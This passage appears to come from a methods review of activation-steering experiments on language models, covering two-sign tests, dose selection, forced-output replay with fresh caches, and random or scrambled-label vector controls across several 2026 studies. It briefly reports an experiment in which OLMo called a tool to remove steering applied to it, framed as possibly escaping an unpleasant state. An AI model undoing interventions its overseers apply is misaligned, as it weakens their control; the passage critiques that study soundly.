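| "Dishonesty" direction, Llama 3.1 8B | +27 | +25 | 1 | +26 |

All figures are percentage points. For the cheating feature, the two interventions may not be equally strong, since holding a feature at zero can be a much smaller change than holding it at a high value.

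Zolfaghari rightly drew no causal conclusion. Most of the effects were small for a test with 60 questions per condition, and the error rate did not move steadily with the dose in any of the seven runs. The rise in Llama's error rate is too big to be sampling noise, but most of the steered Llama replies that Zolfaghari inspected were the same few characters repeated over and over. The scoring program recorded whether each reply was closer in meaning to a correct or an incorrect reference answer, even when the reply was gibberish.

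The two-sign test has limits. A real effect can fail to reverse with the sign. For example, a timid model and a reckless one might both cheat more than a steady one. The two signs also don't always disrupt output equally. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that coherence in Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at lower doses, and more steeply, when steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one. An experimenter could mistake the resulting difference between the signs for an effect of the concept. Finally, the test can't distinguish a changed judgement from a direct push on the token "Yes", because both would reverse with the sign.

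The result can also depend on which outcome the experimenter measures. In Zhou's earthquake task, adding the fear vector made the model flag more buildings and subtracting it made the model flag none, so the verdicts pass the test. But the model wrote a damage report on each building before giving its verdict, and adding and subtracting the vector both raised the average severity in those reports by a similar amount. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that fear makes the model see more damage and therefore flag more buildings.

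### When the reply breaks its format

The bets in *Representation Without Control*, the study of risk-taking in Gemma 3 4B, also fail the two-sign test. The vector was meant to separate realised gains and losses from paper ones. At a strength of 50, adding it raised the average bet by 7 Swiss francs and subtracting it raised the average by 12, on a scale up to 1,000. The median change was zero at every strength.

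These averages are hard to interpret because a program can still extract false bets from broken replies. The prompt required exactly two whole numbers, but 222 of 648 replies did not comply when the vector was subtracted. The failure rate depended on which AI model had written the prompt as well as on steering. With Claude Sonnet's prompts, 106 of 216 replies failed, compared with 46 of 216 for GPT-5.4's.

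The study therefore repeated its analysis on the replies that contained exactly two whole numbers, comparing each with the unsteered reply to the same prompt. Subtracting the vector still raised the average bet, this time by 7 francs, and the median was still zero. This average is more trustworthy, but steering affects which replies pass the filter. If the vector affects betting most on the prompts where it also breaks the format, the filter removes those cases.

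Zhou computed the probability of each of three fixed verdicts and took the most likely one, which avoided parsing the final verdicts. Every run then yields a valid answer, even if the model is thoroughly broken, so this method also needs an accuracy check.

Since the betting result was null, it also matters whether the vector could change Gemma's output at all. In a positive control, Gemma classified each scenario as settled or on paper. The share of "settled" answers rose from 14.0% to 19.8% with the vector added and fell to 12.0% with it subtracted. Both changes were in the expected direction, but they were small, and accuracy stayed near chance. The control also used a slightly different version of the vector, and a set-up mistake duplicated the instructions in some prompts. Because the positive control was so weak, the null result may be due more to this particular intervention than to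 Gemma's bets not depending on the distinction.

### The low-dose reply and the choice of window

Some of the worst disruption comes from excessive doses, so it is reasonable to suggest that experimenters use lower doses at which the text is coherent and the behaviour still changes. Zolfaghari's smallest nonzero dose was a vector as long as the model's average activation at that layer. By contrast, the fear vector that Zhou kept was about 7% as long as the activations it was added to.

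Weaker steering disrupts output less, but it still causes some disruption and also reduces the intended effect. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods of changing the behaviour of two Gemma models and found that the target effect and the side effects generally both grew as strength increased. No activation-steering method had a stronger target effect than a well-written prompt without also having greater side effects.

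Choosing the window after seeing the results can also exaggerate the effect of steering. A sweep over ten layers and nine doses gives 90 combinations. Some will show a large change in behaviour and acceptable coherence by luck alone, so an experimenter who reports the best combination is partly reporting luck. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk in part of their own work, where they chose each method's strength using the same prompts they used to evaluate it.

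Researchers are also free to choose the quality threshold. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) counts only results with a quality score above 85, but also tabulates how the measured gains change with the threshold, so readers can see whether a conclusion depends on it.

Choosing the dose on one set of data and testing it, unchanged, on another corrects for selection. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for seven behaviours in four models. In each case, Raj chose the layer from behaviour alone, then the dose with the largest gain at that layer among those that kept the loss on three ability tests within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. A dose met the limit only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval did.

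The gains in behaviour held up very well on new data, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the selected and held-out effects. The claim that the doses were harmless held up less well. At the 1-point budget, only 37.5% of the chosen doses both changed the behaviour and stayed within budget on the new data, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5. Some of the failures at 1 point may reflect imprecise measurement, since even a harmless vector can appear to exceed so small a budget. Still, all of these doses would have looked safe on the selection data alone. Some of the chosen doses also harmed abilities outside the three tests.

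Zhou also froze the dose. On the photographs used for selection, the fear vector at 0.5 had raised the share of "fear" labels by 7.5 points, but on 280 new photographs the same dose raised it by 45.7 points. Only a quarter of the new photographs were frightening, so the model must have wrongly labelled at least a fifth of the 280 as "fear". A dose that looks mild on one set of inputs can be strong on another, so the experimenter has to repeat the accuracy check on every set where they measure the effect.

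## Forcing the output: the same words with and without steering

Even when a steered model's reply is fluent and accurate, the model may only be reacting to what it has just written. A forced-output baseline tests this by giving the model the same words with steering off.

### Building the baseline

The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the steered model as usual. Save the prompt, the sampling settings and the exact tokens of the reply. Saving only the visible text is riskier, because software can split the same string into different tokens when it reads it back in.
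2. Cut the reply just before the behaviour under study. If the outcome is a yes-or-no answer, the cut comes right before the answer. If it is a change of course, the cut comes before the change, since otherwise the saved text already contains the result.
3. Turn the steering off, clear the KV cache, and feed in the prompt and the saved tokens, placing the tokens in the model's own reply. If the old cache stays in place, the model still consults results that it computed under steering.
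4. Measure the same outcome in the same way. For a single answer token, one pass gives the probability. A behaviour that unfolds over several sentences needs many continuations, with the same sampling settings and the same scorer as in the original experiment.
5. Replay the saved tokens once more with the steering on. The result should match the original run. If it doesn't, the replay itself has changed something.

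The outcome in step 5 minus the outcome in step 4 is the effect of the hidden-state channel for that text. Two studies from 2026 used versions of this procedure. In one, the words alone were enough to produce the behaviour. In the other, part of the effect remained after the experimenters fixed every word.

### A model that interrupts itself

McKenzie and colleagues put 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, to Llama-3.3-70B while steering it towards an unrelated subject. They added the vector for one sparse autoencoder feature, which they call a latent, to the residual stream at every token the model generated. They tuned the steering strength for each latent so that first attempts at an answer scored about 30 out of 100.

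In one transcript on McKenzie and colleagues' project page, a model was asked how to calculate probability while being steered with a latent for human body positions. It advised standing with your feet together and counting how many times you feel a "zap". After a passage about sitting, it broke off, wrote that it had made a mistake, and explained probability properly. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

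Llama explicitly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies, and in 3.8% the restart also improved the answer. Four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of their steered replies. Without steering, none of the five models restarted in a total of 7,892 trials.

The absence of restarts without steering shows that steering causes them, but not how. The unsteered answers scored 90.9 on average, so they had little to correct. In a February 2026 preprint, McKenzie's group wrote that the model corrects itself because it detects a deviation from expected activation patterns. But the model may simply notice that its answer is off topic, as when it gives advice about zaps in reply to a question on probability.

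The prefilling control tests this simpler explanation. The experimenters took the opening characters of steered, off-topic replies, placed them at the start of Llama's reply and let the model continue without steering.

| Condition | Runs | Restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, 500 characters supplied | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, 1,100 characters supplied | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
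| Unsteered, 1,500 characters supplied | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, 2,000 characters supplied | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, same prompts, no text supplied | not reported | 2–3% | about 50% |

Off-topic words are therefore enough to make Llama restart, even when its activations contain no vector to detect. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that the text channel raises the restart rate by 7 to 13.5 percentage points and the hidden-state channel lowers it by 4 to 11.5 points. On this reading, the vector leads the model to write text that triggers restarts, but also makes the model less likely to restart after writing it. Each unsteered rate is based on only 13 to 26 restarts, so the differences between prefix lengths may be mostly noise.

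### How the prefixes were chosen

The steered rate of 2–3% is well below the 7.4% in the main experiment. According to the appendix, the control needed long off-topic replies to cut prefixes from, so it left out prompts on which the model had corrected itself early. This selection lowers the steered rate. There is no obvious reason it would raise the unsteered rate, and it might even lower that rate if the replies Llama corrected early were the most plainly off topic.

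Another weakness of the comparison is that every unsteered run began with off-topic text, whereas the steered model wrote new replies to the same prompts. Some of these replies may have stayed on topic and needed no correction. A full forced-output baseline would also give the prefixes to the steered model, as in step 5 above. Without that run, the gap between the two restart rates is a poor estimate of how much steering suppresses restarts.

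The comparison with 7.4% is a safer basis for the main conclusion. Even with the shortest prefix, the unsteered model restarted about as often as the steered model in the main experiment. The restarts would be evidence that Llama had noticed the vector only if the unsteered rate were close to zero.

Other results also fit the simpler explanation. When the experimenters added a line to the prompt telling the model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic, the steered restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. The restarts don't depend on the autoencoder either. With vectors built from random Wikipedia article titles instead, 3.6% of 278 replies contained a successful restart, close to the original 3.8%. Any vector that makes the model write about the wrong subject might cause restarts.

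About 95% of unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of steered ones. This gap is expected if the vector keeps pushing the model off topic during its second attempt. In the probability example, the corrected answer still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

### Staying on topic after the restart

Half of the steered restarts succeed even though the vector remains active throughout. Ordinary text continuation might be enough to explain this, because a model that has just written two sensible sentences about probability tends to write a third. The matched-prefix experiment tested this explanation on 447 episodes of self-correction.

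Steered replies with no prefix scored 8.7 on average. When the experimenters supplied an on-topic opening of matched length and let the steered model continue, the score rose by about 22 points to 30.4. Text the model wrote after correcting itself, also under steering, scored 54.5, about 46 points higher than the replies with no prefix.

McKenzie's group concludes that text continuation doesn't fully explain the recovery. That may be right, but the 24-point gap between 30.4 and 54.5 has at least two other possible sources.

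One is selection. The study counts an episode as successful resistance only if the later attempt scores higher than the first. If the 447 episodes met that condition, their later attempts had to be fairly good, while the continuations from the supplied openings included both good and bad ones.

The words also differ. In the example, the model had written that its earlier methods were not real before it turned to probability. An on-topic opening contains no such warning against returning to body positions. To hold the words fixed, the experimenters could cut each corrected reply shortly after the restart, replay it under steering with a freshly built cache, and sample several new continuations. If those also scored about 54, the text would be enough to explain the recovery. If they scored much less, either selection or something stored in the original cache would have to explain the difference.

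### Switching off 26 latents

McKenzie's group also looked for the internal mechanism behind the restarts. They paired each of the 38 questions with an unsteered answer, shuffled the answers among the questions, and searched for latents whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs. They found 26, which they called "off-topic detectors". They then held all 26 at zero while steering the model as before.

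As a control, the experimenters drew three sets of 26 other latents that were active about as often and as strongly as the original ones, then reran the same prompts with the same random seeds.

| Latents set to zero | Replies | First-attempt score | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,877 | 26.3 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| The 26 selected latents | 4,875 | 27.4 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
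| 26 matched random latents (three sets) | 14,450 | 27.1 | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The selected latents clearly matter. Removing them cut restarts by a quarter without lowering the quality of the first attempt, and removing random latents had no such effect. Only three random sets were tested, but each was tested on a large sample.

The evidence for the name "off-topic detectors" was weaker. Eight of the 26 latents were, if anything, more active on matched pairs, the opposite of what a detector should do. On 20 new questions, removing only those eight reduced successful restarts from 5.0% to 2.9%, and removing only the other 18 reduced them to 3.3%. With about 240 replies per condition, these percentages are roughly 12, 7 and 8 replies, so they are weak evidence that the ablation works on new questions. They do not support the idea that the 18 detector-like latents are responsible for the ablation's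 effect.

The ablation also can't distinguish between the two explanations of the restarts. The experimenters found the latents by comparing texts, without steering, so the latents may well respond to a mismatch between question and answer. A model that detects this mismatch by reading its own output would need some internal mechanism to do so, and removing that mechanism would also reduce restarts. The finding that these latents were 4.4 times as active in off-topic passages as in replies that had stayed on topic fits both explanations too. Switching off the 26 latents in the prefilled, unsteered runs would help distinguish between the explanations. If restarts fell by a similar proportion, the latents would be part of how the model responds to text.

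McKenzie and colleagues narrowed their claims accordingly. In the preprint, they reported causal evidence for dedicated circuits that check internal consistency. In the final appendix, they describe the latents only as "self-correction-associated" and do not claim to have cleanly characterised a detection circuit. In their lay summary for the published version, they say that the visible restart is often a response to the model's own off-topic text. They keep the stronger claim, which rests on the matched-prefix experiment, only for staying on topic afterwards.

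### Two zones and two caches

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) wanted to know whether language models act on states with positive or negative valence, meaning states that are good, like contentment, or bad, like dread. They set out to separate the effects of the words from the effects of the activations.

They built the vector from short first-person passages, 56 for each of four positive and four negative states. They averaged each model's activations over the passages, subtracted the negative average from the positive one, and removed the ten directions along which activations on 96 neutral passages varied most. For each model, a dose of 1 was the greatest strength at which most of the text remained coherent. In OLMo-2-32B, the study's main model, the vector added at this dose was 30% as long as a typical activation.

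In each session, the model visited two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. It visited each zone six times and wrote a few sentences about its "present experience" on every visit. The experimenters steered it during all its visits to one zone, the conditioned zone S, and during none of its visits to the other, the unconditioned zone U. Then they switched the steering off and asked which zone it wanted to continue in. Because the vector was no longer active, it couldn't directly raise the logit of an answer token.

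The outcome is the choice margin,

m(c) = log p_S(c) − log p_U(c)

where p_S(c) and p_U(c) are the probabilities of the two zone names when the model consults cache c. A positive margin favours the conditioned zone.

Berg and Kaiser computed this margin twice for each session. The original cache is the one left over from the session, so it contains results that the model computed under steering. For the unsteered cache, they fed the whole transcript through the model again with steering off. The visible words are identical in both cases. At dose d, the margin with the unsteered cache measures the text channel, and the difference

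Δm_gen(d) = m(c_original(d)) − m(c_unsteered(d))

measures the hidden-state channel.

The text channel was easy to see in the transcripts. In one session at a dose of −1, the model wrote that the silence in Zone N1 felt "like it's crushing my chest", while the other zone had music and laughter. It chose the other zone, as any reader of the transcript could have predicted. Across 300 sessions with OLMo, the margin rose with the dose even when the model reread the text without steering. But it rose more steeply with the original cache, so the words didn't account for all of the effect.

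Steering can also affect what the model writes about the unsteered zone. In that session, the model described the unsteered zone as starkly different from the frightening one, although the vector was off while it wrote this. The text channel therefore includes any effect of the steered passages on the unsteered ones.

### Text that nobody steered

One objection to this first design is that the experimenters used the same words when they compared caches, but those words came from a steered model. A model might respond to a match between cheerful text and a cheerful cache, in which case the hidden-state effect would appear only with steered text.

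In their second design, Berg and Kaiser let the model write all twelve passages without steering. They then processed that same transcript at each dose, adding the vector only at tokens belonging to visits to the conditioned zone, and computed

Δm_fixed(d) = m(c_steered(d)) − m(c_unsteered(d))

One OLMo session shows why they subtracted the unsteered margin. The model had described Zone W6, the conditioned zone, as warm and scented with vanilla, and Zone H0 as sterile, like a laboratory. Without steering, the margin already favoured W6 by 1.78 nats (units of natural logarithm), or odds of about 6 to 1. With steering at a dose of 1, it was 3.53 nats, or about 34 to 1. The hidden-state effect in this session was the difference, 1.75 nats. The model chose W6 both times, so a tally of choices would have missed the effect.

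Over 160 OLMo sessions, the margin rose steadily with the dose. Since the same words stood behind every dose, they can't explain the rise.

The two designs estimate the effect of the hidden-state channel, one with the steered text in place and the other with the unsteered text. Berg and Kaiser compared these estimates in seven models, using 40 matched runs each. The estimates differed detectably in three models, by 11–16% of the effect, but not in the other four. For these choices, the effect of the cache depends only slightly on which text is in place.

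The experimenters could even reverse the model's preference by keeping the text written under one sign of steering and rebuilding the cache with the opposite sign.

Another variant removed the descriptions, so each visit consisted of only the sentence naming the zone and an empty reply. More positive steering still moved the choice towards the conditioned zone in all seven models, and in six of them the effect was larger than for any of 24 random directions. The vector is therefore unlikely to work only by changing how the model reads words like "vanilla" and "sterile".

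Steering had not simply disrupted the models' memory of the passages either. When asked to repeat word for word the first passage about a zone, five of the seven models did about equally well at all doses, but Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-24B did worse as the dose rose.

### Random vectors, other concepts and the opposite question

Even with the words fixed, the remaining effect could come from disruption or a general reaction to steering. Berg and Kaiser therefore repeated the experiments with random directions of the same length, 8 in the first design and 24 in the second. In OLMo, these directions moved the choice much less than the valence vector did, and their effects centred near zero.

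Random directions carry little meaning for a model, so the experimenters also built vectors for three other contrasts: indoor and outdoor, large and small, and fast and slow. These vectors had the same length as the valence vector and were nearly orthogonal to it (absolute cosines of at most 0.07). As a positive control, the experimenters steered the model with each vector and asked it the matching question, such as whether its surroundings were large or small. In most cases the answer shifted in the intended direction.

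In the five models with a clear valence effect, the other concepts moved the choice of zone less than valence did. Some of these concepts shifted it in the same direction whether the experimenters added or subtracted the vector, which suggests a general preference for or against a steered zone. The positive control applied the vector while the model read the question, so it doesn't show that largeness or speed would leave an equally strong trace in the cache.

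Steering might also make the conditioned zone's name more prominent in the cache, so that the model would name it in reply to any question. Asking which zone the model would rather avoid tests for this. A tendency to repeat the name would raise the margin on both questions, whereas a preference should raise one and lower the other. The effect reversed in every model that had shown one on the original question, and in most of them it became larger. Berg and Kaiser then combined the two questions into a single measure,

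½ [m(continue) − m(avoid)]

which cancels any push towards the zone's name that is equally strong on both.

Two of the seven models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, showed no robust hidden-state effect. Stronger steering tended to make Gemma avoid the conditioned zone more, whatever the vector, and Gemma reacted strongly to random directions. Forcing the text can't show that an effect is specific to valence, so someone who had fixed the text but tested only negative valence might have reported that Gemma avoids negative states. The evidence for Qwen3-32B was mixed. The valence vector beat every random direction when the visits contained only the zone's name, but not after a single ordinary visit. The first design also gave less consistent results across models than the second. OLMo's pattern recurred in three of the other six models when steered models wrote the text, and in four when the text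 was unsteered.

Comparing training stages provides another control. Berg and Kaiser gave the same transcripts and the same vector to four versions of OLMo, from the base model to the finished assistant. The effects through both channels were small in the base model, grew when developers trained the model on example conversations, and grew most when they trained it on pairs of better and worse replies. This suggests that the model has to learn to use the vector before putting it into a cache moves the choice. The valence vectors built separately from each version were almost identical, with cosines above 0.995, so the direction already existed before the model learned the behaviour.

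### When the visitor is someone else

Berg and Kaiser framed their study as a test of whether models have a stake in their own states. They argue that a model that was in a bad state in Zone N1 should prefer to be elsewhere, much as an animal avoids a place where it was hurt. The hidden-state effect fits this account, but it also fits one in which steering attaches a pleasant or unpleasant association to the zone's name. The model could then use that association without treating the state as its own.

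To test this, they rewrote some of the visits so that a person called Maya, rather than the model, was in the zone. They steered the model while it processed the passages about her visits, then switched the steering off and asked the model to choose for itself. The table gives the effect of steering during Maya's visits divided by the effect of steering during the model's own, using the combined measure. A value of 1 means it made no difference whose visit it was.

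| Set-up | OLMo-2-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations, stay or leave | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Separate conversations, which zone to be sent to | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Both visitors in one conversation, stay or leave | 0.88 | 0.80 | not tested |

If the model avoided Zone N1 because it had felt bad there itself, steering Maya's visits should have affected its choices much less than steering its own. In most of these comparisons, steering Maya's visits had about as much effect, and sometimes more. Steering the model's own visits had a moderately larger effect when both visitors appeared in one conversation, and in Llama when the question was where to be sent. But steering Maya's visits always produced at least two thirds of the effect of steering the model's own. Berg and Kaiser conclude that choice followed the valence attached to a zone, largely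 regardless of whose visit they had steered.

A defender of the original framing could reply that the vector changes the model's activations whether or not the text is about Maya, so the steered state is always the model's own. That is a fair point about the design, but it doesn't help the claim. If the model is in the same state in both cases, the experiment has no condition in which the zone has a pleasant association and the model isn't in a pleasant state, so the model's choices can't show which of the two it acts on. The fixed-text results establish only that valence steering leaves a trace in the cache and that the model later uses this trace when it chooses.

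The last experiment in the study lacks a forced-output baseline. The experimenters gave OLMo a tool that would remove any steering. OLMo used it on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with about 7% under random directions and 4–5% under positive steering. The vector was still active when the model called the tool, but the model could also read the replies it had written under steering, so the higher rate may not be an attempt to escape an unpleasant state. Berg and Kaiser acknowledge that this design doesn't separate the effect of the vector from the effect of the text. Replaying the steered replies to an unsteered OLMo with the same tool would show how often the text alone leads it to request a reset.

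### Text the model would not have written

A forced-output baseline relies on the assumption that the unsteered model processes the replayed text as it would process its own. This assumption can fail because the steered model may have written sentences that the unsteered model would almost never produce.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model was more certain of the next token, as measured by lower entropy in its output probabilities, when it read its own answer than when it read any other model's. The entropy difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1–0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion, so replay is a cleaner control in small models than in large ones.

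The experimenters also tested prefills. A Llama model asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting has usually settled on a topic before its first token. When the experimenters started the reply with "Haggis is", the model was less certain over the next few hundred tokens than when the question itself was about haggis. The same happened with seven other subjects. Prefills may also have effects beyond this uncertainty. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes recognise prefilled text as not their own, or drift back to their usual answer without remarking on it.

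Both reactions could distort a steering result. If foreign text makes the model less certain, its answer to a two-way question may move towards even odds. The estimated effect of the text channel would then be too small, and that of the hidden-state channel, which is the remainder, too large. The restart experiment could instead overestimate the effect the words had in the original run, because an unsteered Llama may restart partly in response to how unlikely it would be to write the passage placed in its reply.

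Experimenters can check whether unfamiliar wording explains the outcome by recording how probable the replayed text is under the unsteered model and seeing whether the outcome varies with that probability. They can also supply text that is equally improbable but unrelated to the steered concept. For the restarts, a suitable comparison would be a fluent passage that Llama wrote in answer to another question. If that passage led to as many restarts, unfamiliar wording could not be the main cause.

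Berg and Kaiser's second design used unsteered text, so the unsteered model read its own words while the steered model read words it might not have chosen. This reverses the mismatch in their first design. Because the two designs gave similar estimates, the mismatch probably had little influence on their result. An experimenter who runs only one design can't make this comparison.

Fixing the text removes only the effects of steering that pass through the text. The remaining effect may be no more than a dislike of steering in general, as in Gemma. It can also include a change in how the model interprets the words, since steering acts while the model is reading them, so the model may interpret identical transcripts differently in two runs.

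Finally, two estimates that match well in one experiment may not match in another. Words and activations contributed almost independently to the simple task of choosing between meaningless zone names. Nobody knows whether they also do so in the restart experiment, because McKenzie's group measured how often an unsteered model restarts after off-topic text, but not how often a steered model restarts after the same text. The matched-prefix experiment measured answer quality instead of restarts.

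## Replacing the steering direction

Even with the words fixed, a steering effect may not depend on one particular vector, as Gemma-3-27B's reaction to random directions showed. To test for this, an experimenter replaces the steering vector with another one and changes nothing else. How much the comparison proves depends on what the replacement has in common with the original. The usual choices, from the most lenient to the strictest, are:

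1. a random vector of the same length;
2. a random vector drawn from the main activation subspace, meaning the few directions along which the model's activations vary most;
3. a random vector rescaled until it changes the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does;
4. a vector rebuilt from the same texts by the same procedure, after scrambling the labels that say which text in each pair shows the concept.

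Item 3 is a rule for setting the dose, so experimenters can combine it with any of the others. They can also replace the steering direction with a vector for another concept, like the ones for size and speed in the valence study.

### A random vector of the same length

To make a random vector, the experimenter draws every coordinate from a normal distribution and rescales the result to the length of the steering vector. In d dimensions, the cosine between the two vectors averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, so they are almost always nearly perpendicular when d is large.

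This control can give a clear result. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) looked for the direction that best separated English from Chinese sentences in Qwen 3.5-2B. Adding that direction at layer 18 produced replies to English prompts that were 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of equal length. Steering from Chinese to English cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while a random vector left it at 86.6%. The contrast was weaker in the late layers of Llama-3.2-1B, where random vectors also caused some drift between languages.

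This test is easy to pass when the steering vector makes a model write Chinese, because a disrupted model doesn't start doing that by accident. But disruption may well stop a model from doing something it normally does, so a random vector can match the real one when the steering is meant to suppress a behaviour.

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested steering on disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI", using a disclaimer vector built from average activations for each of three models. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 7B gave disclaimers in 40% of its replies to questions about itself. Adding the vector raised the rate to 70%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 30%. But a random vector of the same length lowered the rate by 25 percentage points, more than twice as much as subtracting the disclaimer vector did. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the random vector had little effect.

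In Qwen, therefore, the 10-point fall is not evidence that the model relies on a disclaimer direction. The 30-point rise is stronger evidence, because the random vector moved the rate the other way. Maczan writes that magnitude can't explain the random vector's effect because the two vectors were equally long, but the random vector may still have changed Qwen's output much more than the disclaimer vector did. Maczan also describes only one random direction, which may have been unusual.

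A random vector can also fail where other vectors succeed. In the Qwen experiment by Shih and colleagues, the task vector achieved 54% of the reference effect and a random vector only 17.5%, but three other comparison vectors, which had structure rather than random coordinates, achieved 61–67%. A researcher who tested only the random vector would have wrongly concluded that the task vector was special.

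### Why equal length is not equal dose

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Let p(t) be the probability of token t without steering, and q(t) its probability with steering. Then

KL = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if steering changes nothing. If a model was evenly split between two tokens and steering makes the split 71% to 29%, the KL divergence is about 0.10.

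For small interventions, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, give the approximation

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

Here v is the vector and c is the strength. F is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to small changes in the activations. The number vᵀFv is the average squared rate at which the tokens' log-probabilities change as the activations move along v, weighted by each token's probability.

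Suppose two vectors both have length 1, but vᵀFv is 0.2 for one and 0.002 for the other. At strength 1, the KL divergences are 0.1 and 0.001, so the second vector must be ten times as strong to produce the same divergence as the first. By this approximation, the random direction in the truthfulness experiment by Li's group, with a KL divergence of 0.02 against 0.27, needed to be about 3.7 times as strong for a fair comparison.

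The approximation also shows what remains to be compared once the doses are equal. Let s be the score for the behaviour, and ∇s its gradient, the direction in activation space that raises the score fastest. If κ is the chosen KL divergence, the change in score is roughly

Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

The factor √(2κ) is the same for every vector, so any difference between vectors comes from how well each one lines up with the behaviour relative to how much it disturbs the output in general.

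Luo and colleagues measure the KL divergence on unrelated prompts. If the divergence were measured on the test questions, some of it would be the effect under study, so matching would remove part of what the experimenter wants to compare. However, the dose depends on which unrelated prompts are used, so two vectors that match on one set may not match on another.

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used a method called Neural FOXP2 to edit features inside Llama-3 8B and make Hindi its default language. Some of their controls matched the edit's change in entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Others matched the edit's KL divergence over the first few tokens of the reply. They counted a prompt as a success only if both the token probabilities and a language detector showed a shift to Hindi.

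| Intervention | Hindi by default | Shift to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Neural FOXP2 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Entropy-matched control | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| KL-matched control | 0.35 | 0.14 |

On these figures, a generic disturbance produces about a third of the gain in Hindi, but it also produces more Spanish. Entropy is the weaker of the two matches, because a model can move 90% of its probability from one word to another and keep the same entropy while its output changes completely. The Hindi and Spanish figures may also be unreliable, since Saha and colleagues label the speed and memory figures in the same appendix as unmeasured placeholders. Until someone repeats the comparison, it is more useful as an example of the design than as evidence.

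### An audit with 960 replacement vectors

In August 2026, Luo and colleagues published the most thorough test so far of a single steering vector. They built a vector against sycophancy for Qwen3-14B by averaging the differences between paired texts, and added it at layer 28. They then measured the difference in logits between the desired answer and its opposite on 128 test questions. The vector raised this difference by 4.23 on average.

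They then drew 320 replacements from each of three families, for a total of 960 interventions. The fully random vectors could point in any direction. The subspace vectors were random combinations of the eight directions along which activations varied most. The scrambled-label vectors were computed from the original pairs, but each pair's difference was kept or reversed by a coin flip.

Luo's group gave every vector the same dose, a KL divergence of 0.09–0.11 over 16 tokens on neutral prompts. They searched for each vector's strength using those prompts alone, so nobody could tune a vector to the behaviour. They also registered the pass mark in advance.

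| Family | 95th percentile of effects | Draws at or above 4.23 | Adjusted p-value | Spread of cosines with the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0.014 |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0.338 |
| Scrambled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 0.577 |

The spread is the standard deviation. If k of B replacements do at least as well as the real vector, the p-value is

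p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

The extra 1 counts the real vector as one of the draws. Luo's group compared the vector with three families, so they applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one. No adjusted value may be smaller than the one before it.

The threshold for the adjusted p-value was 0.01, so the steering vector beat the fully random and subspace vectors but narrowly failed to beat the scrambled-label ones. With two exceedances instead of four, the adjusted p-value would have been 0.0094. At the more common threshold of 0.05, the vector would have passed against all three families.

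The full audit also had a requirement for the questions on which steering worked worst. Luo's group took the seventh-smallest of the 128 individual effects, which was −1.5, so the vector lowered the score by 1.5 or more on at least seven questions. About 97% of the fully random vectors did at least as well on this measure, and the steering vector failed against every family, so the overall verdict was negative. But Luo's group never established how strong an effect this part of the test could detect, and they treat the verdict as a failure to prove specificity rather than as evidence against it.

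### Scrambled labels that still point the same way

Scrambling the labels sounds as though it should remove the concept from the vector. Often it doesn't.

If 100 pairs of texts all differ by the same vector d, and coin flips keep 55 of the differences and reverse 45, the average is 0.1d. This points in the same direction as the original steering vector, so rescaling it to the same dose recovers that vector exactly. If the flips keep 45 and reverse 55, rescaling gives the exact opposite vector. Any other uneven split also gives one of these two vectors, and an even split averages to zero.

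Real pairs are less consistent. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i, and u a vector of length 1 that points along the average difference. Luo and colleagues show that the spread of the cosines between scrambled vectors and the original is about

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where rms is the root mean square over the n pairs. With random signs, the part of the average that lies along u has a typical size of rms(dᵢ·u)/√n. The whole average has a typical length of rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. The factor √n cancels, so collecting more pairs doesn't solve the problem.

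For the audited vector, A was 0.606, close to the measured spread of 0.577. Random directions in d dimensions have a spread of 1/√d, so 0.577 is what they would have in only three dimensions. Fully random vectors had a spread of 0.014, as expected in Qwen3-14B's 5,120 dimensions. The subspace vectors had a spread of 0.338, close to the 0.354 expected for random directions in eight dimensions, which implies that the steering vector lay almost entirely inside the main subspace. A quarter of the scrambled-label vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the steering vector, and about one in twenty had a cosine above 0.9.

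Only four scrambled vectors outperformed the steering vector, and all four were similar to it, with cosines of 0.80, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.93.

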